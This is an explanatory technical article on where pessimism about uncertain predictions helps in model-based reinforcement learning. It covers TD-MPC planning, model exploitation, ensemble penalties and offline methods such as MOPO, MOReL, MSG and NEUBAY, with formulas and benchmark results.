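# Pessimistic value estimates in model-based reinforcement learning: whether they help during acting or only during training

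## How planning with a learned model goes wrong, and what pessimism changes

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its actions will lead to, and it plans with those predictions. The predictions are never quite right, and some plans look good only because the agent has mispredicted their outcome. Pessimism usually refers to methods that lower a plan's estimated value when the predictions about it are uncertain. Designers have applied these methods at several points in the learning process, but they have not settled whether the agent should be pessimistic when it chooses the actions it carries out or only during training.

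### The learning loop and the planner

At every time step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a simulated robot, perhaps the angles and speeds of its joints) and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of all future rewards. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight.

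*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines the model-based approach as one that uses a model of the environment and learns a value function or policy for all states. With a model, the agent can try out a sequence of actions without executing it, then go back to the same state and try another. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy.

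Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, combined the two in an agent named TD-MPC, and a family of later agents builds on it. In its world model, an encoder network compresses the observation into a list of numbers z, a dynamics network f predicts the next z from the current one and an action, and a reward network R predicts the reward. A value network estimates the return from that point on, and a policy network suggests actions. The agent alternates between collecting data, by planning with these networks and acting on the plan, and training the networks on a replay buffer, the store of its past experience.

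The value network's training target for a state is the reward that followed plus γ times the next state's value, as estimated by a slowly updated copy of the network. The agent can therefore learn from every step without waiting for an episode to end, but an overestimate in one state raises the targets for all the states that lead to it.

Model predictive control (MPC) turns the model into behaviour. The agent searches for a good sequence of H actions from the current state, executes only the first, observes where it has landed, and searches again. H is small. It is three in BMPC, a 2025 agent of the TD-MPC family, and six in EfficientTDMPC, which Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient TDMPC*, built on top of BMPC. So short a plan leaves out most of the future, and the planner makes up for this by adding the value network's estimate at the end. The score of a plan is

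$$\hat{Q}(z_0, a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H V(z_H), \qquad z_{h+1} = f(z_h, a_h).$$

The sum consists of the predicted rewards along the imagined path and a last term, the terminal value, which estimates all the reward after the path ends. The dynamics, reward and value networks can each be wrong, and an error in an early predicted state carries over into every later one.

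The planners in this family search for the highest-scoring action sequence by sampling. The cross-entropy method draws many action sequences from a normal distribution, scores them, and keeps a small share of top scorers (the elites). It then moves the mean and spread of the distribution to match the elites and draws again. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) weights all the samples instead of discarding the low scorers. In the plain form defined by *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026), a sequence with cost J gets the weight e^(−J/λ), and the new plan is the weighted average of all the samples. A low temperature λ gives the best sample most of the weight, and a high one spreads the weight almost evenly, according to *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025).

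TD-MPC mixes the two methods. One decision runs as follows, with the steps that Hansen and colleagues laid down and the numbers that Evers and colleagues use when their agent acts:

1. The planner takes the mean of the previous solution, shifts it by one time step, and resets the spread to a large value.
2. It samples 512 action sequences, with 24 suggestions from the policy network among the candidates.
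3. It runs each candidate through the world model and computes its score.
4. It keeps the 64 best, weights them exponentially by score, and fits a new mean and spread to them.
5. After six such rounds, or eight for bodies with more than 20 action dimensions, it draws a sequence from the final distribution, and the agent executes the first action.

### Model exploitation

A plan can score high because it is good or because the networks overrate it, and the search selects for both. Researchers call it model exploitation when a plan is chosen because it is overrated. This can happen even if the networks are unbiased, because the search picks the highest of many noisy estimates.

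Suppose that 512 plans all have the same true value, and that each plan's score has an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, and that score is too high by about 3 standard deviations, because that is the typical size of the largest of 512 such errors. This happens even though the individual scores are right on average. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans, from about 2.3 standard deviations for 64 plans to just under 4 for 10,000.

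A real planner overestimates less than this in a single round because it averages its elites, and the best 64 of the 512 are overrated by only about 1.65 on average. But it then samples the next round around them, so the search keeps moving toward plans that the errors make look better.

Assuming equal true values simplifies the arithmetic but hides the loss from choosing the wrong plan. If the true values also vary with standard deviation 1, the chosen plan is a little over 2 better than the average plan, while a planner with perfect estimates would have found one that was 3 better. The errors therefore remove nearly a third of what planning could gain. Errors of unequal size do more harm. If half of the 512 plans stay near familiar states, their errors might have standard deviation 0.5, while the other half lead into states the agent has hardly seen and have errors with standard deviation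 2. With equal true values again, the top familiar plan is overrated by about 1.4 and the top unfamiliar one by about 5.6, so the planner will nearly always choose a plan that leads where its predictions are worst.

Evers and colleagues measured exploitation in trained networks. On four tasks, they reloaded saved agents and planned from 512 stored states, once using the score from a single dynamics network and a single value network, and once using the average over four dynamics networks and two value networks. They scored every plan under both estimates and by running its three actions in the simulator, each time relative to the action the policy network would have taken. Plans optimised for the single pair scored very high under that pair, but their return in the simulator was much lower, and often worse than that of the policy's own action. Plans optimised for the average had a smaller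 predicted advantage, which was closer to their advantage in the simulator. The simulator covers only three steps and the learned value networks supply the rest of the return, so this check would miss errors that those networks make about real states.

Sampling noise can also mislead a planner, but it is easier to fix. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (Sharma and Precup, 2026) works through a toy case with two actions whose true expected values are 0.057 and 0.025. A planner that averages the value of a few randomly drawn next states often picks the worse action, because only a narrow band of next states is valuable and most draws miss it. More draws remove this mistake, but they don't remove an error in the learned network, which affects every draw. Such errors are largest early in training. Hansen and colleagues therefore started TD-MPC with a one-step horizon and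 lengthened it gradually, arguing that the model's bias would otherwise dominate the plan.

### Averaging over an ensemble

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. Researchers commonly estimate it by training an ensemble of networks to make the same prediction. The networks' predictions agree where the data settle the answer and differ elsewhere. The planner can use the average of these predictions and, separately, how much they disagree, but only the use of disagreement leads to pessimism.

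Averaging reduces the noise. If four members make independent errors with standard deviation 1, the error of their mean has standard deviation 0.5, and the winner among the 512 equal plans is overrated by about 1.5, half as much as before. Real members do not err independently. If the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean over N members is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N},$$

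which never falls below ρ. At ρ = 0.5, four members leave a standard deviation of 0.79 and an overrating of about 2.4. A thousand members would still leave more than 2.

The ensemble members' errors are probably substantially correlated. In EfficientTDMPC, the four dynamics networks share one encoder and one reward network, and they train on the same replayed trajectories from different starting weights. The two value networks train toward the same target. A mistake in the encoder or the target therefore affects every member, and the members can agree on a wrong estimate. The agent also combines the four dynamics networks with the two value networks to produce eight estimates, so each network contributes to more than one estimate. Evers and colleagues acknowledge that treating the eight as independent understates the uncertainty, but they report no problems from this in practice.

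*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, the classic example of a planner that uses averaging. PETS has five dynamics networks, each trained on its own random resample of the data. Each network outputs a probability distribution over next states, to account for randomness in the environment that no amount of data removes. For every candidate action sequence, PETS sends 20 simulated copies of the current state through the ensemble and averages the rewards they collect. It uses the cross-entropy method to search for the sequence with the highest average, then follows MPC by executing the first action and planning again. Evers and colleagues list PETS among the methods that put a penalty in the planner, but the algorithm that Chua and colleagues published contains only the average. A wide spread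 of outcomes can still lower a plan's score if the reward has a narrow peak that the scattered copies miss, though it can raise the score if the reward has a different shape.

On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic, a well-known model-free method. When Chua and colleagues compared designs, ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the simple cartpole, and a single deterministic network did worst. The choice of technique for carrying uncertainty forward through a plan made only a minor difference. The comparison is evidence that ensembles predict better, but it doesn't show what a planner would gain by avoiding plans on which the ensemble's members disagree.

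### Penalising disagreement

A planner that penalises disagreement usually does it with a lower confidence bound. It computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the members' scores for a plan, and ranks plans by

$$\mu - \beta\sigma,$$

where the penalty coefficient β sets how much each unit of disagreement costs. At β = 0 only the average remains. Two plans with scores from four members show how the ranking can turn around:

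| Plan | Members' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − 1 × deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 13, 7, 7 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 9.5, 9.5, 8.5, 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

An averaging planner chooses A. With any β above 0.4 the planner chooses B.

A penalty can remove the advantage that errors give to unfamiliar plans, while averaging only shrinks it. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar plans, averaging over four independent members halves the errors in both groups, so the best unfamiliar plan still beats the best familiar one, by 2.8 to 0.7. Subtracting three times the true size of the error from single estimates instead lowers the unfamiliar plans by 6 and the familiar ones by 1.5, which leaves the best of each group close to zero, the correct value. But the true size of the error can't be computed during planning. The planner has to use the disagreement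 among a few members, which is a rough estimate and is small when they all share the same mistake. Averaging doesn't remove shared mistakes either.

Taking the minimum over the members is another form of pessimism. With two members, this equals the lower confidence bound with β = 1, because the lower of two numbers is exactly one standard deviation below their mean. The minimum becomes more pessimistic as members are added, because each one might give a lower estimate. Sharma and Precup use the minimum of two value networks in their value targets to counter overestimation.

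Values of β do not carry over from one agent to another. Evers and colleagues divide the variance by the number of estimates before taking the square root, so their σ measures the uncertainty of the mean. With eight estimates, their β of 10 subtracts about 3.5 ordinary standard deviations. The coefficient can also vary within one agent. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) describes PL-MPC, a robot-control agent whose planner compares the disagreement about a terminal value with recent disagreement. The coefficient is half its maximum when the disagreement is average, approaches the maximum when it is unusually large, and shrinks when it is unusually small.

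### Where pessimism can enter

The survey by Moerland and colleagues maps the links between planning, learning and acting. An agent can plan over its learned model, train its policy or value network on the result of planning, act on the plan, or act directly on the policy. Pessimism can attach to these links at five places:

- Simulated rollouts, when the agent trains on imagined experience. It can lower the imagined reward wherever the model is uncertain, as the agent MOPO does when it learns from a fixed dataset.
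- Value targets. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, train five value networks and build each target from the lower estimate of two that they pick at random.
- Policy targets, in agents whose policy network imitates the planner. BMPC and EfficientTDMPC refresh these targets by rerunning the planner on stored states, which they call reanalyze. The agent never executes the refreshed actions, and Evers and colleagues point out that interaction may therefore never correct an error that the planner exploited there.
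- Actions that collect training data. The penalty goes into the score of the planner that acts in the environment while the networks are still learning.
- Actions at evaluation, after training, when only the return matters.

The same agent can be pessimistic in one part and neutral in another. PL-MPC's baseline averages two value networks in the planner and takes the lower of two in the value targets. Boyalakuntla and colleagues add their disagreement penalty to the planner's terminal value but not to the value targets, so PL-MPC collects its training data with a pessimistic planner. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, PL-MPC's return was 387 on a hard balancing task, compared with 98 for the baseline, and 466 on a hurdle course, compared with 199. On the running task its return was lower than the baseline's, at 658 against 852. The results vary widely between repeated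 runs (PL-MPC's standard deviation on the balancing task is 255). PL-MPC also changes the value targets and the policy's training as well as the planner. In ablations on two tasks, these three changes interacted differently on each, so it is hard to credit the gains to the penalty.

Pessimism in one part of the agent also affects other parts. A policy network that has learned from pessimistic value targets proposes candidate actions to the acting planner and supplies the actions used to compute the value targets. An agent may therefore act more cautiously because of a penalty in its training, even if its acting planner has no penalty.

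The consequences of a mistake differ between the two kinds of acting. Take plan A from the table, and suppose one half of the ensemble is right about it. If an agent in training executes A and its true value is 13, the agent has found something much better than B. If the true value is 7, the agent loses 2 on that attempt, the poor outcome goes into the replay buffer, and the networks learn to score A lower. Either way, the disagreement shrinks. With a penalty, the agent would have chosen B, on which the members already agree, and the uncertainty about A would have remained. Chua and colleagues considered epistemic uncertainty especially useful for directing exploration, which means seeking it out.

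This self-correction has limits, because once the agent has corrected one error, the planner may find another close by. This is more likely when plans have many dimensions. The simulated dog in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks, has 38 action dimensions, so a six-step plan for it consists of 228 numbers. Some mistakes also keep the agent from collecting useful data. If a humanoid falls and the episode ends, the agent learns nothing about the states it would have reached on its feet, so a cautious planner might gather more useful experience.

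At evaluation the networks usually no longer change, so executing A teaches the agent nothing and exploration is no longer a reason to choose it. That alone does not justify a penalty. If the ensemble's mean is right on average about plans like A, then A returns 10 on average and B returns 9, and choosing B because of the penalty lowers the agent's average return by 1. The penalty helps only to the extent that the mean overrates uncertain plans more than certain ones. There is reason to expect this, since A may have ranked first among 512 candidates because the model overestimated its return. Averaging and any caution in training reduce this bias, but only experiments can show how much remains in a trained agent.

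## MOPO and MOReL: pessimism when no new data can be collected

An agent that learns offline has only a fixed dataset of past experience. If its model overrates an action, it cannot correct the mistake by trying that action, so most researchers treat pessimism as the default. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes pessimism as the generic recipe for offline decisions and gives the example of medicine, where an optimistic policy might recommend a treatment that looks effective only because the data on it are limited.

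MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, brought pessimism to offline learning with a model. Both train a policy in an imagined environment and make that environment worse than the model predicts wherever the model seems unreliable. An environment's states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount formally define a Markov decision process (MDP), so researchers call the altered version a pessimistic MDP.

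### MOPO's penalised reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, started from MBPO, an online method that trains a policy on short rollouts in a learned model, each beginning at a recorded state. They replaced the predicted reward r with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where u estimates how wrong the model is about the effect of action a in state s, and λ is the penalty coefficient. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the practical algorithm as a single iteration of MBPO. An ensemble of dynamics networks learns from the dataset once. Soft Actor-Critic then trains the policy on rollouts through the ensemble, with the penalty subtracted at every step.

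The penalty comes from a formula for how much a model misjudges a policy. Let η(π) be the return of policy π in the real environment and η̂(π) its return in the model. Then

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[G(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where the states and actions are those that π visits in the model. G is the expected real value of the next state that the model predicts, minus the expected real value of the next state that the environment would produce. Nobody can compute G without knowing the real values. But if rewards never exceed r_max in size, |G| is at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the predicted and the real next state.

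If u is at least as large as this distance everywhere and λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ), the return in the penalised model never exceeds the real return, so training the policy on penalised rewards raises a lower bound on its real return. The best policy in the penalised model also has a real return at least as high as that of any other policy π, minus 2λ times the discounted sum of u that π accumulates in the model. This guarantee is strong only relative to policies that stay where the model is accurate. The bound uses the absolute value of G, so MOPO also penalises errors that make the model underrate an action.

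In practice u is not an upper bound on the error. Yu and colleagues assume an oracle that supplies one, but their implementation uses a heuristic instead, the largest noise estimate among the ensemble's members. This heuristic measures the width of the widest predicted distribution, not how much the members disagree, so it can be small where every member is confidently wrong. The coefficient also differs from the theory. At γ = 0.99 the formula gives λ = 99 r_max, while Yu and colleagues tried values of 1 and 5. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the units of u differ between theory and practice, but the penalised return is no longer a proven lower bound.

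### MOReL's halting state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard cutoff where MOPO uses a graded penalty. A detector labels a state-action pair as known only if the total variation distance between the model's predicted next-state distribution and the true one is guaranteed to be at most α. Known pairs follow the model's predictions. Unknown pairs send the agent to an extra state, HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at each step. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ is 1 and γ is 0.99, then HALT has a value of −100, the worst possible return.

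An agent trained under MOPO's penalty may pass through states where the model is uncertain if the reward beyond them is large enough. Yu and colleagues considered this an advantage. In MOReL, by contrast, a single unknown action ends the simulated episode.

The guarantee for MOReL bounds the error in both directions. Let J be a policy's return in the real environment and J_p its return in the pessimistic MDP with κ = R_max, the largest reward in size. Leaving out a term for errors in the starting state,

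$$J - \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\alpha - \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big] \;\le\; J_p \;\le\; J + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\alpha,$$

where T is the step at which the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment. The right-hand side limits how far the pessimistic MDP can overrate a policy. The left-hand side limits how far it can underrate one, and the term with T is the price of pessimism. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, a good policy that reaches unknown territory at step 100 may be underrated by about 73, and one that gets there at step 500 by only 1.3. The terms with α are harsher. They come to 19,800α when real returns can only range from −100 to 100, so α has to be well under 0.01 before the bound rules anything out.

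Kidambi and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns only from the dataset must lose about as much as MOReL (up to a logarithmic factor) when the best policy reaches situations the dataset doesn't cover. The loss comes from the missing data, so a less pessimistic method could not avoid it in every environment. Such a method might still do better in the environments found in practice.

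The assumption that the model is accurate on known pairs fails in practice. MOReL trains four dynamics networks and labels a pair unknown when the largest distance between any two predictions exceeds a tuned threshold. If all four networks make the same mistake, their predictions agree and the pair is labeled known.

### The results of 2020

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. For each robot they built five datasets of a million time steps, using a partly trained policy with different amounts of added noise. MOReL had the highest average return on 12 of the 20 datasets, and the best earlier method, a variant of BRAC, on 5. MOReL's 12 were all the Hopper and Ant datasets and two of the Walker2d datasets. On the noise-free Hopper data its return was 3,642, against 2,774 for the best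 baseline. The policy that had collected the data scored only about 1,000, so the pessimism did not confine the agent to imitation. But with data from an untrained random policy, the return on Ant fell from 3,663 to 1,001.

In the comparison most relevant to pessimism, Kidambi and colleagues removed it and trained the same kind of policy in the plain learned model. This policy often performed as well as the best model-free offline methods of the time. But its return in the real environment was unstable, and on Hopper and HalfCheetah it dropped after a few hundred updates, as one would expect if the policy had begun to exploit the model. MOReL improved almost steadily, and its return in the pessimistic MDP never rose much above its real return. Stability matters more than these learning curves suggest, because an agent without access to the environment cannot measure its real return and stop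 training at the peak. Yu and colleagues likewise found that unpenalised MBPO did surprisingly well offline, and that MOPO improved on it.

Both systems apply pessimism only during training. During evaluation, the policy network maps the real state to an action without using the ensemble or a penalty, and the real environment has no HALT state. Any caution the agent shows comes from the policy's weights. If the robot reaches an unfamiliar state, MOReL's training hasn't taught the policy how to recover, because the imagined episodes ended at that point. These results therefore support pessimism during training, but they don't test whether a further penalty when the agent acts would help. Testing that requires an agent that still plans with its model after offline training.

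### Which uncertainty measures track the model's errors

The heuristics replace a bound that the theory needs, so their quality matters. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared them on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. They first trained models on one dataset and measured the models' errors on data that other policies had collected. For a harder test, they trained policies in the model without any penalty, selected those whose return the model overestimated most, and replayed in the simulator the actions those policies had taken in the model. This second test covers the errors that arise when a policy exploits the model.

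The standard deviation over the whole ensemble, which combines the members' disagreement with the noise they predict, tracked the true error slightly better than the measures used in MOPO and MOReL. On HalfCheetah, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.82 on other policies' data, compared with 0.78 for MOPO's measure and 0.79 for MOReL's. On the exploited rollouts, the three correlations fell to 0.61, 0.58 and 0.58. There was no such drop on Hopper. Two measures based on likelihoods and on divergences between the members' distributions had correlations near zero on HalfCheetah's exploited rollouts. An uncertainty measure can therefore become less reliable where a policy has learned to exploit the model, and a larger coefficient does not help if the measure ranks the errors wrongly.

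The measures detected inaccurate predictions better than they detected distance from the data. A policy under such a penalty can therefore visit new states if the model predicts them well. Methods that tie the policy to recorded actions do not allow this. Lu and colleagues also found that errors along a rollout tend to come in spikes, after which the model often returns to valid states. This favours longer rollouts and larger penalties than the original MOPO used.

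Tuning made a large difference. Lu and colleagues searched over the uncertainty measure, the penalty coefficient, the rollout length and the number of models separately for each of twelve locomotion datasets. Their version of MOPO went from an average D4RL score of 34.2 to 65.2, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, with significant gains on nine datasets. On Hopper's medium-expert data, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8 with a coefficient of 39 and rollouts of 43 steps. The selected measure was an ensemble standard deviation or variance on nine datasets and MOPO's own measure on three. MOReL's published average was 64.4, but it was measured on a newer version of the datasets with better data.

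Lu and colleagues call it unrealistic to tune the penalty for each environment. When they fixed the measure, set the rollout length to 20, and let the algorithm adjust the coefficient, the average was 49.0, or 43% above MOPO. That average is probably a better guide to what an offline user could expect, and a good part of the jump to 65.2 therefore depended on per-dataset choices. So a weak result with one penalty and one coefficient is poor evidence against pessimism in general.

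### Pessimism after value learning or inside it

MOPO subtracts its penalty from the reward, so the penalty passes into the value targets and accumulates over the rollout. One could also train the value networks neutrally and apply the pessimism only when the policy learns from them. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compared these options for ensembles of value networks without a dynamics model. With independent targets, each network i learns from its own estimate of the next state:

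$$y_i = r + \gamma\, Q_i(s', \pi(s')).$$

With shared targets, all networks learn from one lower confidence bound:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\operatorname{mean}_j Q_j(s',\pi(s')) - \operatorname{std}_j Q_j(s',\pi(s'))\Big).$$

In both cases the policy then maximises the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Mathematically, the effect of shared targets is worse than just adding more caution.

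Ghasemipour and colleagues worked out the bounds for infinitely wide networks under a fixed policy. Let δ_i be what is left of network i's random starting values at the next state-action pairs after one round of fitting, and let the matrix C hold the weights with which the training targets determine the predictions at those pairs. Repeated updating multiplies errors by B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …. With a coefficient of 1, the amounts subtracted from the average estimate approach

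$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[(B\,\delta_i)^2\big]}, \qquad \text{shared: } B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\delta_i^2\big]}.$$

With independent targets, each network's errors accumulate along the whole trajectory, and the spread between networks is measured at the end. With shared targets, the spread is measured at each step and summed. Suppose every step contributes an uncorrelated error of size σ, each prediction depends only on the step after it, and γ = 0.99. The penalty is then 100σ with shared targets and about 7σ with independent targets, because many of the errors cancel when the targets are independent.

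In the cases so far, the shared form is only too cautious, but it can also turn the intended penalty into a bonus for uncertainty. This can happen because the weights in C can be negative, since raising a target in one place may lower a network's prediction somewhere else. For example, with two uncorrelated errors of sizes 1 and 3 and weights 1 and −0.5, the independent form subtracts √(1 + 2.25), or 1.8. The shared form subtracts 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which *raises* the estimate by 0.5. The independent form can't do this, because the square root it subtracts is never negative. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of small random problems with linear value functions, discarded the runs in which learning could diverge, and found a bonus of this kind in 221.

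Their algorithm, MSG, uses independent targets and puts the pessimism in the policy's objective. On the two largest AntMaze tasks of D4RL, where a simulated ant navigates a maze, MSG with 64 networks scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method in their comparison. Versions with shared targets, which differ from MSG by two lines of code, failed completely on the AntMaze tasks. Sharing targets did less harm on the locomotion tasks. A shared lower confidence bound over four networks did worse than no ensemble at all, but a shared minimum over four networks matched MSG, and a shared minimum over 64 fell behind it on 7 of 12 datasets.

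This supports neutral value learning followed by a pessimistic policy objective, at least for large ensembles and tasks with rare rewards. It is weaker evidence against the minimum of two value networks that agents such as TD-MPC2 use in their shared targets. On narrow datasets, such as expert-only recordings, Ghasemipour and colleagues had to add a term to MSG that lowers the value of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones, because an ensemble trained without bad actions cannot predict how bad they are. Once trained, the MSG policy acts without any penalty, as MOPO's does.

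### Offline learning without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent challenge to pessimism. Its agent, NEUBAY, treats an ensemble of 100 world models as a sample of possible environments and maximises the average return over them. For each imagined rollout, it draws one model and keeps it to the end. The policy has a memory, so it can work out from experience which kind of environment it is in.

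Removing the penalty brings back the overestimated values, and NEUBAY controls them with long rollouts. With γ = 0.99, the value network's estimate has a weight of 0.95 in a target built from 5 imagined rewards and 0.13 in one built from 200. A long rollout therefore replaces most of the value estimate with predicted rewards, which Ni and colleagues found less biased. NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to end a rollout, stopping when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. MOReL also stops at a threshold but gives the agent the worst possible return there, while NEUBAY uses the value network's ordinary estimate of the remaining return, without a penalty. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold so that rollouts became short, the average locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

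On the newer D4RL locomotion datasets, NEUBAY scored 80.1, compared with 83.6 for VIPO, the best conservative method, and 70.3 for MOPO. On NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data, it scored 64.7 to VIPO's 73.3. On AntMaze it scored 28.8, far behind the best model-based method's 64.9. It had the highest mean score on 7 of 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on three of them. It did best where the data were poor or moderately varied, and was among the best methods on only 3 of the 15 datasets with decent but narrow data.

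Ni and colleagues then added a MOPO-style penalty back into NEUBAY. The scores below are averages. The penalty coefficient multiplies the disagreement, measured relative to its average in the dataset.

| Benchmark | No penalty | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 tasks) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 tasks) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
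| Adroit robot hand (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

No single coefficient clearly raises the average score on any of the four benchmarks, but the effect of the penalty varies widely between tasks. With the right coefficient, which differed between the two tasks, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper's medium data and from 20.8 to 35.9 on a pen-handling task with human demonstrations. The test also somewhat favours the unpenalised agent, because Ni and colleagues had tuned its other settings without a penalty and kept them fixed. They tuned on returns in the real environment, as is common in offline benchmarks.

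Other recent work keeps the penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for real robots, where a fall is worse than a low score in a simulator. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical. The amount of pessimism needed seems to depend on the data. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) cites an earlier observation that sufficiently diverse data might reduce the need for pessimism, which fits NEUBAY's weakness on narrow datasets.

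NEUBAY also changes how the agent acts. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines, one that pays out half the time according to the dataset and one that the dataset never covers. With a large enough penalty, an agent plays the familiar machine for all 100 rounds. NEUBAY's approach is to try the other machine briefly and stay with whichever pays more, which loses a little if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. In the robot tasks, removing the agent's memory cut the AntMaze score from 43.2 to 1.3, but it lowered the D4RL locomotion score by only about four points and raised the NeoRL score by two.

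## Pessimism at decision time when the model is frozen

MOPO and MOReL train policies that act without using a model. An agent can instead keep its offline-trained model and plan with it at every step, and its designers must then decide whether the planner should avoid uncertain plans. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the same reason for caution here as in offline training, which is that no new data corrects the agent's errors. If frozen networks overestimate a plan's value in some state, they will do so every time the agent returns there. But if a penalty on uncertainty rules out a good plan, that error also goes uncorrected.

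### Planning with an offline-trained model

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) introduced LOOP, which adds a planner to an agent trained by an existing offline method. The planner ranks action sequences by a lower confidence bound over an ensemble of models. It draws these sequences from the offline policy, which also keeps the plans close to the recorded actions.

A bound in the same paper shows what planning gains and what it risks. It limits how far an agent that plans H steps ahead can fall short of the best policy:

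$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\Big[C(\epsilon_m,H,\gamma) + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H\epsilon_v\Big].$$

Here ε_v is the largest error of the value network, ε_p is the loss from an imperfect search, and C grows with the model's largest error ε_m, measured in total variation distance. At γ = 0.99, a five-step plan multiplies the value error by about 39, while looking one step ahead with a perfect model multiplies it by 198. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the five-step plan also adds about 19,800 times ε_m. With planning, the agent therefore relies less on its value network and more on its model, which may be inaccurate outside the offline data.

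On D4RL's locomotion datasets, LOOP improved on two offline methods, CRR and PLAS, by an average of 16% and 29% respectively. These comparisons are between a penalised planner and no planner, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

### A robot arm with a penalised planner

Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023) tested the penalty more directly in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*. They trained TD-MPC on recorded data, let it act, and then continued training it on a small number of new attempts. They first made the offline training cautious. In ordinary TD-MPC, the value target includes the value of an action chosen by the policy, which may not occur in the data. They replaced that value with the output of a separate network, V, which learns only from recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high estimated value. The policy network also imitates recorded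 actions and favours the better ones.

The planner can still propose actions that the dataset doesn't contain, so Feng and colleagues trained five value networks and subtracted their disagreement at every step of the plan:

$$\hat R = \sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t\big(R(z_t,a_t)-\lambda u_t\big)+\gamma^h\big(Q(z_h,a_h)-\lambda u_h\big), \qquad u_t=\operatorname{std}_i\,Q_i(z_t,a_t).$$

With a horizon of five, γ = 0.99 and the same disagreement u at each step, a plan's penalties add up to 5.85λu. Feng and colleagues set λ to 1 for the robot arm and a simulated walking robot, 3 for AntMaze and 20 for Hopper, so the total penalty on an uncertain Hopper plan could be 117u.

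The penalty can miss errors in the predicted dynamics because the agent has only one dynamics network. If that network wrongly predicts that a plan leads to a familiar state, the value networks may agree on the state's value, and the penalty will be small. Feng and colleagues accepted that an ensemble of the whole world model might measure uncertainty better, but they wanted a planner light enough to run on a real robot.

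The robot, an xArm, used cameras to observe its workspace. It had to move an object over a target (reach), lift an object (pick), or put a pot in a toy sink (kitchen), and it learned from 120 to 200-odd recorded attempts per task. The simulated tasks were Hopper, AntMaze, four-legged walking, and pushing and picking with the same kind of arm. The table compares the full method with a TD-MPC agent that received the same offline data but none of the changes. The robot results are success rates in percent, and the last row averages success rates and normalised returns.

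| Task | TD-MPC, offline | Full method, offline | TD-MPC, fine-tuned | Full method, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (robot) | 50 | 72 | 78 | 89 |
| Pick (robot) | 0 | 0 | 28 | 50 |
| Kitchen (robot) | 0 | 11 | 61 | 78 |
| Nine simulated settings | 11.8 | 46.0 | 55.1 | 84.7 |

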